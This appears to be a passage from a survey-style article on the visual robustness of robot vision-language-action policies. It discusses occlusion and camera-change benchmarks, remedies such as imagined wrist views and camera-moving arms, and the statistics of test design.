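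Memorised positions may not explain every failure with a moved target. Reaching a new place or grasping a turned object also requires a movement that the demonstrations may not contain, so a model could locate a moved bowl and still fail to pick it up. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 37.2 per cent when only the arm's starting pose changed, even though the objects were in their training positions. One could separate the two causes by recording where the gripper goes first, which success rates don't show.

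### Two changes at once

A real scene often changes in several ways at once. A robot that moves to another room gets new lighting, new walls and a slightly different camera position. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes to see whether two changes together did more damage than expected from their separate effects.

Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with only one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Let $S$ be the sum of all four. The measure, which they call the compositionality gap, is

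$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}}{S}-\left(\frac{s_{10}+s_{11}}{S}\right)\left(\frac{s_{01}+s_{11}}{S}\right)$$

Imagine the same number of attempts under each of the four conditions, and keep only the successful ones. The first term is the share of successes that happened with both changes present. The brackets contain the share that happened with one particular change and the share that happened with the other. If the changes acted independently, the first term would equal the product of the brackets. The formula simplifies to

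$$\Delta=\frac{s_{00}s_{11}-s_{10}s_{01}}{S^2}$$

so $\Delta$ is negative whenever $s_{11}$ is below $s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$.

Suppose that a robot makes ten attempts under each condition. It succeeds 10 times in the normal scene, 8 times in dim light and 5 times with a moved camera. Dim light leaves it with 80 per cent of its success and the moved camera with 50 per cent, so with both changes it should succeed $10\times0.8\times0.5=4$ times. In that case $\Delta$ is zero. If it succeeds only 3 times, the four numbers add up to 26 and

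$$\Delta=\frac{10\times3-8\times5}{26^2}\approx-0.015$$

Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 attempts for each single change and each pair. The expected rates below follow from the single rates and the model's 97.1 per cent success in unaltered scenes:

| Pair of changes | Each alone | Expected together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8%, 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Background and noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
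| Light and camera | 82.1%, 57.3% | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Camera and noise | 57.3%, 71.5% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Layout and light | 71.8%, 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

The observed rate was below the expected one in all fifteen pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in all but three, which all involved lighting. The largest shortfall came from combining new backgrounds with a moved camera. New backgrounds seemed fairly harmless on their own, but they reduced success from 57 to 38 per cent when the camera had also moved.

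The result is more striking because some tasks are probably harder than others under any change. If so, both changes would tend to make the same attempts fail, and the success rate with both would be higher than the product of the success rates under each change alone.

Fei and colleagues take the negative gaps as a sign that the model's internal representations mix the different changes together. A simpler possibility is that the tasks tolerate only small errors. Suppose a grasp succeeds if the gripper is within 3 cm of the right spot, and each change shifts the gripper by 2 cm in the same direction. The grasp succeeds under either change alone, but both together shift the gripper by 4 cm and it misses. This would produce a negative gap even if the network handled each change separately. Under either explanation, testing one change at a time overstates how robust a model will be in a new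 room.

### Training on altered scenes

Fei and colleagues also tried a remedy that amounts to domain randomisation for a model that learns by imitation, without reward. They replayed the recorded movements from LIBERO's demonstrations in scenes with new lighting, textures, camera positions, noise or added objects, and kept the replays that still completed the task. They also reworded instructions. They then used the resulting set of more than 20,000 demonstrations to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT further.

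On the final benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, average success rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Most of the gain came from camera changes, where success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. Success rose from 78.6 to 89.3 per cent with noise and from 68.7 to 77.6 per cent with layout changes. With lighting and background changes, it was already above 90 per cent and rose by 2 to 3 points.

The camera result is impressive, but it is closer to interpolation than extrapolation, because the training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees. It shows that a large pretrained model can learn to handle many viewpoints if its training includes them. PAIR-VLA's performance dropped steeply just outside its range of camera angles, which suggests that a wider gap between training and test views would have lowered this score too.

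The new data also contained no moved targets, because replaying a recorded movement seldom works once the target is somewhere else. Every added demonstration therefore paired a new image with an old movement. This works well for teaching a model to ignore wallpaper, but it doesn't reduce the model's reliance on memorised positions and may even increase it. The improvement in layout could come entirely from the added objects.

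### Objects that block the view

None of the seven changes is designed to hide the target. *LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) contains 2,000 versions of the LIBERO tasks in which another object blocks the view of the target.

For each task, a program picks out the target the robot needs to see, which is the object it must handle, the place where that object must go, or both. The program draws a line from the third-person camera to the target and places an obstacle along it. The obstacle is another LIBERO object, chosen so that it cannot be confused with anything in the task. It has weight and volume, unlike the patches that earlier tests pasted over the image.

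Li and colleagues then ran three checks. The obstacle had to hide enough of the target without hiding almost all of it, and it could not collide with anything when the scene started. The original demonstration still had to complete the task when the program replayed it.

They measure severity by comparing the number of pixels the target occupies with and without the obstacle:

$$S_{\text{occ}}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{visible}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

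If the target normally covers 400 pixels and 100 remain visible, the severity is 0.75. The least severe quarter of each group counts as light, the middle half as medium and the most severe quarter as heavy. Because the labels are relative to the group, a light obstacle can hide up to 60 per cent of the target in Spatial tasks, while anything above 37 per cent is at least medium in Goal tasks.

In the main tests, the models had only the third-person camera. The last three columns divide the occluded tasks by what the obstacle hides:

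| Model | Original tasks | Occluded tasks | Object to be handled | Destination | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 81.9% | 28.0% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 67.5% | 13.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8% | 48.0% | 35.2% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 89.3% | 49.3% | 40.8% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 90.0% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 67.9% | 9.7% |

Average success fell by 31 to 52 points, and OpenVLA-OFT, the best model in the original tasks, succeeded half as often. More severe occlusion generally reduced success more. Hiding the object reduced it much more than hiding its destination, probably because a grasp has to be more precise than a placement (a can dropped a few centimetres off-centre still lands in the basket).

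These results also qualify the idea that such models merely repeat memorised movements. Li and colleagues had checked that the recorded movement still worked in every occluded task, so a policy that reproduced it exactly would have succeeded whatever stood in front of the camera. The models must therefore have been using the image in some way, even if they rely too much on where objects usually are.

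Part of the drop may come from the obstacle itself rather than from the pixels it hides. It is an unfamiliar object that can distract the model, and it can physically block an arm that takes a slightly different path from the demonstration. A useful control would put the same obstacle next to the line of sight, where it hides nothing. Distraction is unlikely to be the main cause, because added objects had only a small effect in *LIBERO-Plus*, although some of the models there also had a wrist camera.

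### Imagining a second view

The simplest remedy for a blocked view is to add another camera. Adding the wrist view raised the existing models' success by only 2 to 8 points in the original tasks, but by 22 to 46 points in the occluded tasks. An engineer who tested only in uncluttered scenes might have decided that the wrist camera wasn't worth the expense.

Li and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs no extra hardware. Their method, viewpoint imagination (VIM), trains a model to generate the missing wrist image from the third-person image and the instruction. It then chooses an action from the real and the imagined image together. Training starts with image generation alone, then continues with both tasks and the loss

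$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda L_{\text{view}}$$

with $\lambda=0.5$. The real wrist images are necessary only during training.

VIM succeeded in 65.1 per cent of the occluded tasks, 8 percentage points more than UniVLA, the best of the existing models. VIM's imagined images also helped UniVLA, raising its success rate from 55 to 62 per cent in a smaller test. Skipping the initial training on image generation reduced VIM's success rate to 36 per cent.

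An imagined image cannot contain new measurements of the scene. The model infers the hidden part from the visible part and from its training. These inferences will often be right in LIBERO, where objects stay close to their usual places. They would be less reliable in a cluttered kitchen, and Li and colleagues expect inaccurate images when the obstacles hide nearly everything.

Real wrist images worked better than imagined ones. They raised VIM to 74.0 per cent and appear to have helped at least one ordinary model even more. The lowest score without the wrist view was 40.6 per cent, so a model that gained 46 points must have reached at least 86 per cent, if the gains and scores come from the same tests. Imagining the wrist view therefore makes most sense for robots that cannot carry a second camera.

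In *AWAM*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a real wrist camera with imagined views. At the start of each attempt, their system plans a virtual camera's path around the scene, generates the views along it, and stores a summary for the arm to use. The system succeeded in 75.9 per cent of the LIBERO-Occ tasks, only slightly better than VIM's 74.0 per cent with a real wrist camera. Without the imagined views, it succeeded in 64.4 per cent.

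AWAM also shows that a method for handling hidden objects may not help with other changes. In the *LIBERO-Plus* tests, it scored 53.4 per cent with a moved camera, compared with 13.8 for $\pi_0$, but it did worse than $\pi_0$ with new backgrounds (61.1 against 81.4) and with noise (60.7 against 79.0). Even the camera scores are not directly comparable, because AWAM is given depth images and the exact position of each camera, which it needs to correct for the move.

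### Moving the camera to recover the view

A robot that can move its camera can look around an obstacle. *Recovering the View* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2018 study in which Ricson Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train camera and arm movements together. DoorMan's humanoid also learned through reinforcement learning to keep the door handle in view. The policies in the newer tests of blocked views, including those in LIBERO-Occ, learned from demonstrations, so their scores don't show how well agents trained by reinforcement learning would do.

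In September 2026, Luo and colleagues published a simulation of a robot with two arms for handling objects and a third arm that carries its only camera. The five tasks include stacking blocks and putting objects in a drawer. During an attempt, an obstacle appears between the camera and whatever the robot needs to see next, and stays there until another obstacle replaces it.

All policies were trained on demonstrations in which obstacles appeared at the start and at two fixed points in the task. Luo and colleagues then tested them under three conditions: no obstacles, obstacles at the same points as in training, and obstacles at unpredictable times, with up to six after the initial one. ACT and ManiFlow are smaller imitation policies. A-FAR, Luo and colleagues' own method, extends ManiFlow.

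| Policy | No obstacles | Obstacles as in training | Obstacles at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10.3% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| ManiFlow | 45.7% | 60.7% | 15.0% |
| A-FAR | 50.0% | 69.7% | 20.3% |

Every policy did worse without obstacles than with the obstacles used in training. The demonstrations always began with a blocked view, so a clear view was unfamiliar. The randomised Jaco agents had the same trouble with the plain scene. A-FAR fell from 69.7 to 50.0 per cent, which suggests that it overfitted to the practised routine, although Luo and colleagues write that it transfers to clear scenes without doing so. Adding some demonstrations without obstacles would be an easy way to test this.

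Random timing was much harder still for every policy except ACT. The test changes both the timing and the number of obstacles, so it does not show which change lowered performance more.

To find out whether the policies failed to regain the view or failed to use it, Luo and colleagues measured how much of the target each camera movement uncovered. Let $V$ be the number of target pixels visible with the obstacle in place, divided by the number that would be visible from the same camera position without it. The gain is $V$ for the camera's actual position minus $V$ for a camera that stayed where it was when the obstacle appeared, averaged over a short period. If 70 per cent of the target is visible from the moving camera and 20 per cent would have been visible from the stationary one, the gain is 50 points. Both calculations use the same positions of the objects and arms, so the gain excludes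 any improvement in the view that comes from the target itself moving.

When obstacles appeared at random times, $\pi_{0.5}$ and A-FAR had almost the same average gain (34.4 and 34.8 points), but $\pi_{0.5}$ completed only 4 per cent of the tasks while A-FAR completed 20 per cent. Neither completed any block-stacking attempt, although both uncovered much of the target.

An obstacle is a local change, but moving the camera to see past it changes the whole view, so every object appears somewhere else in the image. A-FAR deals with this by converting depth-camera images into positions relative to the robot's fixed base. When Luo and colleagues instead expressed positions relative to the moving camera, the gain in visibility hardly changed (33.1 points instead of 34.6), but the arms were less able to act on what the camera saw. Success fell from 52 to 29 per cent without obstacles and from 23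 to 11 per cent with random obstacles.

They also hid the joint readings from the policy at random during training, because otherwise it could learn to move the camera whenever the arms reached a certain pose, even when nothing blocked the view. This raised success with random obstacles from 19 to 23 per cent and the visibility gain from 31.1 to 34.6 points. Both comparisons rest on a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

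On a real robot with one working arm, A-FAR averaged 73 per cent over three tasks with obstacles, and the best of the other policies averaged 43 per cent. Each score comes from ten attempts per task. The obstacles followed the pattern from training, so these tests did not include random timing, where A-FAR had done worst in simulation.

*EgoReveal* (Kurihara, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) made the problem easier by separating looking from grasping. It used two real robot arms, one to carry the camera and one to pick up the object. The camera arm learned from recordings of people wearing smart glasses who moved their heads to see around an obstacle. It moves until the visible area of the target stops changing, then holds still while the other arm grasps.

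With a moving camera, the robot picked up a partly hidden soft toy in 85 per cent of attempts and a towel in 90 per cent. With a fixed camera, the rates were 35 and 45 per cent, and the arm often reached for the wrong place because the vision system had misidentified part of the obstacle as the target. When the obstacles were not in the training recordings, the robot succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts with the moving camera and 30 per cent with the fixed one.

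Letting the robot decide when to stop looking also improved success, which fell to 55 per cent for the toy and 70 per cent for the towel when the camera arm moved for a fixed time instead. Once the robot has stopped, it does not look again, even if a hand or another object blocks the view during the grasp. The system also identifies the target partly by comparing its colours with a reference photograph, which makes it vulnerable to a change in lighting.

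## How the tests are built and how much they can show

A robot's success rate depends partly on how it is tested. Testers choose which changes to keep out of training, whether to make them one at a time, how severe to make them and how often to repeat each attempt. These choices can lead two groups to opposite conclusions about the same policy, even if neither makes a mistake.

### What to keep out of training

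In a zero-shot test, the agent must not have practised the change. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters, using 80 simulated household tasks for a two-armed robot. In its cluttered scenes, 6 to 15 irrelevant objects stand where the arms need to move, so each is both a distractor and a physical obstacle.

Li and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ by imitation on three different sets of 8,000 demonstrations, then tested it on 12 of the tasks:

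| Demonstrations | Success in clean scenes | Success in cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scenes only | 71.2% | 23.8% |
| Cluttered scenes only | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| Half of each | 77.9% | 50.2% |

The version trained only on clean scenes lost 47 points in clutter, while the version trained on both clean and cluttered scenes lost 28. Only the first loss comes from a zero-shot test, because the second version had already seen clutter in training. Not all of the 47-point loss is due to vision, since the clean demonstrations also contained no examples of steering around an obstacle. Leaving clutter out of training makes the test stricter but the robot worse, so a developer who wants a strict test and a good robot has to train two versions.

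Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSNAP*, made six changes to the scene in front of a real robot arm. Their system turns one photograph into a simulated copy of a scene, where a program can generate extra demonstrations. They trained one version of $\pi_{0.5}$ on 30 real demonstrations of each task and another on a mixture of real and simulated ones. These are averages over ten tasks, with 30 attempts at each task in each condition:

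| Change | Real only | Real and simulated | Share kept, real only | Share kept, real and simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 41.7% | | |
| Object moved 10 cm | 16.7% | 33.0% | 51% | 79% |
| Objects added | 29.0% | 39.0% | 89% | 94% |
| Room light off | 26.3% | 37.3% | 80% | 89% |
| Tablecloth added | 25.7% | 35.0% | 79% | 84% |
| Camera moved | 13.3% | 31.7% | 41% | 76% |
| Arm starts elsewhere | 5.7% | 23.3% | 17% | 56% |

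The mixture did better throughout, but half of its simulated demonstrations varied the same six properties that the test changed. Its scores show that practising these changes helped, but not how the model would cope with changes to other properties.

### One change at a time or several together

RoboSnap's testers made each change separately, so the effect of each one can be measured. For the version with only real demonstrations, performance fell by 7 points with the tablecloth and by 19 with the moved camera. Testing the changes separately also takes fewer attempts. At 30 attempts per condition, the six changes and the original scene need 210 attempts per task, whereas testing every combination of the six would mean 64 conditions and 1,920 attempts.

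Testing each change separately misses the extra damage that changes can do together, which Fei and colleagues measured in *LIBERO-Plus*. *Colosseum V2* (2026), another set of robot tests, therefore adds one condition that applies every change at once. If the success rate there is much lower than the separate results would predict, some of the changes must be making each other worse, but the test doesn't identify which ones.

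Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LocoManiLab*, grouped the changes into three presets for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Low changes textures and lighting. Mid replaces more textures, varies the shading of materials and moves the camera by up to 1 cm and about 3 degrees. High also adds lens distortion, zoom, new robot colours and up to three distractors. Three of their twelve policies had these success rates on 50 familiar tasks that each need a single skill:

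| Policy | Unaltered | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM0.5 | 90.1% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 83.0% |
| XR-1 | 85.2% | 90.0% | 85.4% | 70.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 84.4% | 83.5% | 81.7% | 78.8% |

XR-1 led under Low but came last of the three under High, which is useful to know when choosing between these policies for a changeable home. The result is much less useful for repairing XR-1, because the 15-point drop from Mid to High could come from the lens, the zoom, the robot's colour, the distractors or some combination. The High preset also varies between tasks, because only 38 of the 100 tasks in the full test had room for distractors. Testing High with one of these four changes removed at a time would narrow down the cause and require only four more conditions.

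### Steady changes and flickering ones

A tester also has to decide how long a change lasts. RoboPRO sets the lighting once per episode, but for every frame it redraws the blur and the pixel shift, which moves the whole image by up to 5 pixels.

The choice matters because errors that change direction can cancel out. If each frame's shift is equally likely to be any whole number from −5 to 5 pixels, its typical size is about 3.2 pixels, but the typical error averaged over 25 frames is 0.6 pixels. If a knocked camera shifts the image 5 pixels to one side, the error stays at 5 pixels in all 25 frames and pushes every movement the same way. Rapid changes can still do harm, for instance to a policy that estimates speed by comparing consecutive frames.

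RoboPRO's three visual changes did not measurably reduce success. Average success rose by 3 to 4 points for all three models tested, and by 5 points for $\pi_{0.5}$ with the pixel shift. Li and colleagues suggest that the shifting image may make the model keep checking its aim, but they also attribute the gains to chance. Chance alone could explain gains of this size. If the altered scenes had as many attempts as the ordinary protocol provides, each condition had 480 attempts, and the difference between two conditions' scores is uncertain by about 6 points.

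They also conclude that current policies generalise to unseen visual changes. That conclusion is too broad, because the test's blur was slight, its jitter averaged out and the camera was never moved lastingly. In the same benchmark, clutter lowered success by 9 to 13 points across all 80 tasks, even though these models were trained with it.

### Grading severity

LocoManiLab's presets are ordered by how much they include, so a higher preset is not necessarily harder. XR-1, for example, did better under Low than in the unaltered scene. Physical units are more precise, but they can't be used to compare the severity of different kinds of change, such as turning a camera by 5 degrees and halving the light.

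Tests can produce and measure even one kind of change in different ways. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) tests poor light by multiplying every colour value in the camera image by 0.5, both in simulation and on a real robot. Any laboratory can repeat this exactly, but it leaves out other effects of dimming a real room. The camera also produces more noise and may adjust its exposure, and the shadows move when a different lamp supplies the light. RoboSnap tests poor light by switching off the room light, which includes all of these effects but is hard to reproduce elsewhere.

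Very severe changes can also make a task impossible. The same touch study kept camera positions from which a shelf hid its own opening. Removing them would make the test a fairer measure of the policy, but it would also hide a failure that a badly placed camera would cause in practice. Reporting scores with and without these positions would solve this without further tests.

Combining the results into one number involves another hidden choice about how to weight them. *DIVA* (2026), which uses the *LIBERO-Plus* benchmark, reports that the overall score gives equal weight to each of the benchmark's 10,030 altered tasks. Of these, 1,599 change the camera and 1,142 change the lighting, so camera changes count 40 per cent more than lighting changes. A method that helps mainly with camera changes will rank higher than it would if every kind of change counted equally.

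### Checking that the agent uses its camera

A policy that ignores the image is unaffected by any visual change, so a test of robustness needs a control to check whether the policy uses the image. Fei and colleagues blacked out the cameras, but a black frame is itself an unusual input. A tester could instead feed the policy images recorded in another episode, with the object somewhere else. These look normal but show the wrong position, and a policy that still succeeds as often as before cannot be relying on them.

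Recording more than the final result also helps. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that logs events such as grasping the wrong object or dropping the right one. In one successful episode, the robot first put an orange in the bin, although the instruction did not call for it. RoboPRO counts a success as "hard" only if the robot does not move any other object by more than 1 cm, tilt one noticeably or press heavily on the furniture. In clutter, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts, but only 48 per cent met this standard.

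### Inferring which camera positions work

Most of these tests fix a change and measure success. RoboLab also works in the other direction. Yang and colleagues moved and turned the cameras at random, recorded which attempts succeeded, and estimated which displacements were typical of the successes. If $d$ is the displacement, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(d\mid\text{success})\propto p(\text{success}\mid d)\,p(d)$$

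where $p(d)$ describes how often each displacement occurs in the test. If all displacements are equally common, the left-hand side is high wherever the policy succeeds often.

Suppose a robot makes ten attempts each with a small, a medium and a large displacement of each camera. With the wrist camera displaced, it succeeds 9, 3 and 0 times, so 75 per cent of its successes come from small displacements and none from large ones. This means that the robot needs its wrist camera close to the usual position. With the external camera displaced, it succeeds 9, 8 and 7 times, so its successes are spread almost evenly, at 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

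The real displacements vary continuously, so Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the distribution. They then reweighted the results, because successes would otherwise cluster at the displacements tested most often. One advantage over fixed levels is that nobody has to decide in advance what counts as a large displacement.

They applied this to policies trained on real robot recordings, in two simple tasks such as putting a banana in a bowl. Successes clustered around small displacements of the wrist camera but tolerated larger ones of the external camera. The plain success rates agree:

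| Change | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_0$-FAST | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Coloured light | 97% | 93% | 7% |
| Moving shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Very bright light | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Part of the difference between the cameras may be geometric. The wrist camera is much closer to the objects, so moving it by 5 cm shifts them further in the image. The measure of displacement also adds metres to radians, so a turn of 6 degrees counts about as much as a move of 10 cm, although the two may not be equally harmful.

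The distribution has to be read alongside the success rates, because a robot that succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 per cent of attempts would have the same even distribution as one that succeeded in 90, 80 and 70 per cent, and would look just as robust.

Yang and colleagues conclude that lighting hardly matters, with 90 to 100 per cent success across changes in shadow, colour and brightness. This is true of $\pi_{0.5}$ and nearly true of $\pi_0$-FAST, but not of $\pi_0$, whose success rate was 70 per cent in dim light and 0 per cent in very bright light. $\pi_0$ was a weak policy in general, and there is no score for the unaltered tasks to compare with, but brightness evidently affected it.

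### How many attempts are enough

*Ego Guidance* (2026) compares $\pi_{0.5}$ with a new model, SPAR, that also learns from videos of people using their hands. A real two-armed robot had to move a cucumber from one plate to another while a coloured light cycled on and off. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and SPAR in 9. The study takes this and similar results as a sign that SPAR is less sensitive to appearance.

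To see how much such a result is worth, one can calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range constructed so that it contains the true success rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of attempts and $z=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

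The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 40 to 89 per cent for 7 successes out of 10, and from 60 to 98 per cent for 9 out of 10. The two intervals overlap widely. Overlap alone does not prove that a difference is due to chance, but a direct calculation also shows that chance could explain this one. If the models were equally good and four of the 20 attempts failed, the failures would split three to one or more unevenly 58 per cent of the time.

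The ranking reversed on the second task, handing a flower from one arm to the other, where $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 5 times and SPAR twice under the same kind of light. Over both tasks they succeeded 12 and 11 times out of 20, so there is no evidence that either model copes better with changed light.

The Wilson interval also remains reasonable when the success rate is at or near 0 or 100 per cent. For 10 successes out of 10, the simpler formula $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ gives a margin of zero, as though the robot could never fail, while Wilson's gives a range of 72 to 100 per cent.

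Larger tests are much more precise. Peng and colleagues ran 384 episodes for each PAIR-VLA score, so a score of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 5 points if the episodes are independent. But precision improves only with the square root of the number of attempts, so small differences take many attempts to detect. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that an 80 per cent chance of telling a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 requires about 356 independent attempts with each policy. Running that many is easy in simulation but takes days on a real robot.

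### Training runs and scenes

These margins describe one trained model. A claim about a training method has to allow for the fact that training the same model again, with a different random seed, gives a different policy. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true success rate between seeds, and suppose that a tester evaluates $m$ seeds with $n$ episodes each. The standard error of the average is then roughly

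$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)}{mn}}$$

If the success rate averages 70 per cent and its standard deviation across training seeds, $\sigma$, is 6 points, one seed with 384 episodes gives a margin of error of 13 points. Counting only the variation between episodes would give 5. Running ten times as many episodes reduces the margin only to 12, because the extra episodes test the same policy and don't measure how much the results vary between training runs. Five seeds with 384 episodes each reduce it to about 6.

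In practice $\sigma$ is unknown, and a few seeds give a poor estimate of it. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) calculates its intervals as 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, but with only three seeds the correct multiplier is 4.3. LocoManiLab's scores come from one training run per policy, so they compare twelve particular models and are weaker evidence about the methods that produced them.

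The effect of the training seed varies by method. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested several imitation policies repeatedly on a cheap physical robot arm, to separate differences between seeds from noise in the tests. With ACT, a small policy, models trained with different seeds on the same number of demonstrations differed no more than chance would explain. With SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model, seeds differed mostly in whether the arm started moving. The demonstrations began with a pause, and some of the trained models had apparently learned to stay still.

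The same study found that episodes are not fully independent. When a model repeated the test, it succeeded after 70 per cent of its earlier successes but only 52 per cent of its earlier failures. Some object positions are easier than others, so thirty attempts at ten positions give less information about performance at new positions than thirty attempts at thirty positions.

The same applies to the visual change itself. RoboSnap used only one tablecloth. Its 300 attempts measure the success rate with that tablecloth to within about 5 percentage points, but a checked or shiny one might have had a very different effect. Ten attempts with each of 30 tablecloths would have shown more about the effect of tablecloths in general.

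### Random changes and chosen ones

Nearly all the tests so far draw their changes at random or use a fixed list. Both estimate how a policy does on average, and a good average can hide complete failure in some settings, as it can in training. If $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the success rate in one setting $\xi$ and $\Xi$ is the allowed range of settings, the worst case is

$$J_{\text{worst}}=\min_{\xi\in\Xi}J(\theta,\xi)$$

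Suppose a robot always fails when a lamp shines into its camera from one narrow range of angles, and 2 per cent of random lamp positions fall in that range. A test with 20 random positions will miss the range two times out of three. Even 300 successes in a row show only that the robot probably fails in less than 1 per cent of positions.

That might be good enough if real conditions were also random draws, but they seldom are. If the bad angle is that of the evening sun through a particular window, the robot will fail every attempt for half an hour each day. Somebody who wants the robot to fail can also choose that angle deliberately. The red cube in Dai and colleagues' experiment seemed almost harmless in the main test but not in nine other positions, which suggests how much such choices can matter.

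Finding the worst case requires a search, for instance by testing many settings and concentrating on those where the policy does badly. But with many settings, some can look bad by chance. If a policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time in each of 50 lamp positions and gets ten attempts at each, there is an 81 per cent chance that at least one position will show five or fewer successes. The tester therefore has to test the worst position again with fresh attempts before believing the result.

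Developers can also search for difficult changes during training. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (2025) describes a method called RobustVLA, which is different from Zhang and colleagues' method of the same name. It favours the alterations that most increase the training loss, which measures how far the model's movements depart from the demonstrated ones. This concentrates training on the model's weak points, but the alterations that raise the loss most are not always the most likely to cause failure, because a large departure early in a reach may be easy to correct, while a small one during the grasp can ruin the attempt.

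### From simulated scores to real robots

Tests with hundreds of episodes, many seeds and a search for bad cases are practical only in simulation, so it matters whether simulated scores predict real ones. Researchers usually report a correlation, and the results are encouraging:

- In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated success at picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real trials.
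- In RoboLab, four policies came out in the same order as in RoboArena, a shared programme of real-robot tests, with a correlation of 0.68 between the scores themselves.
- In RoboSnap, the correlation across ten tasks was 0.89 for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 0.85 for $\pi_0$.
- In LocoManiLab, three policies had the same average ranking in simulation and on a real humanoid.

Some of these agreements are weaker than they look. Three policies can be ranked in only six orders, so a useless simulator would match the real order by chance 1 time in 6, or 1 time in 24 with four policies. RoboSnap's figures compare tasks, not policies, and may mainly reflect that tasks that are hard in simulation are also hard on the real robot. LocoManiLab's agreement also disappears on single tasks. For example, Fast-WAM scored higher than GR00T N1.7 at carrying a cup in simulation (85 against 80 per cent) but lower on the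 real robot (50 against 60 per cent).

Simulated success rates can correlate closely with real ones and still be too low. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 for three policies, but simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success. Such a simulator can help people choose between policies, but not decide whether one is reliable enough to use.

A more serious gap for visual robustness is that none of these figures compares the effect of a change in simulation with its effect in reality. A simulator could rank policies perfectly in ordinary scenes and still misrepresent the effect of lighting, because its lamps cause none of the glare or sensor noise that real ones do. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) proposes measures that would detect this. It compares simulated and real success separately for each policy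 and each kind of change, and checks whether the simulator reproduces the ranking of the policies and the pattern of their failures.

Existing results give a reason to compare the effects of lighting changes in simulation and on real robots. In RoboLab's simulator, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in at least 90 per cent of attempts under every change of light. On RoboSnap's real arm, the version trained on real demonstrations kept 80 per cent of its success with the room light off. In the *Ego Guidance* tests, $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 18 successes in 20 attempts to 12 under the cycling coloured light. The tasks, training and lights all differed, so the simulator may not be the cause of the different results. Only a test with the same policy, task and lamp in simulation and on a real robot could show whether it is.
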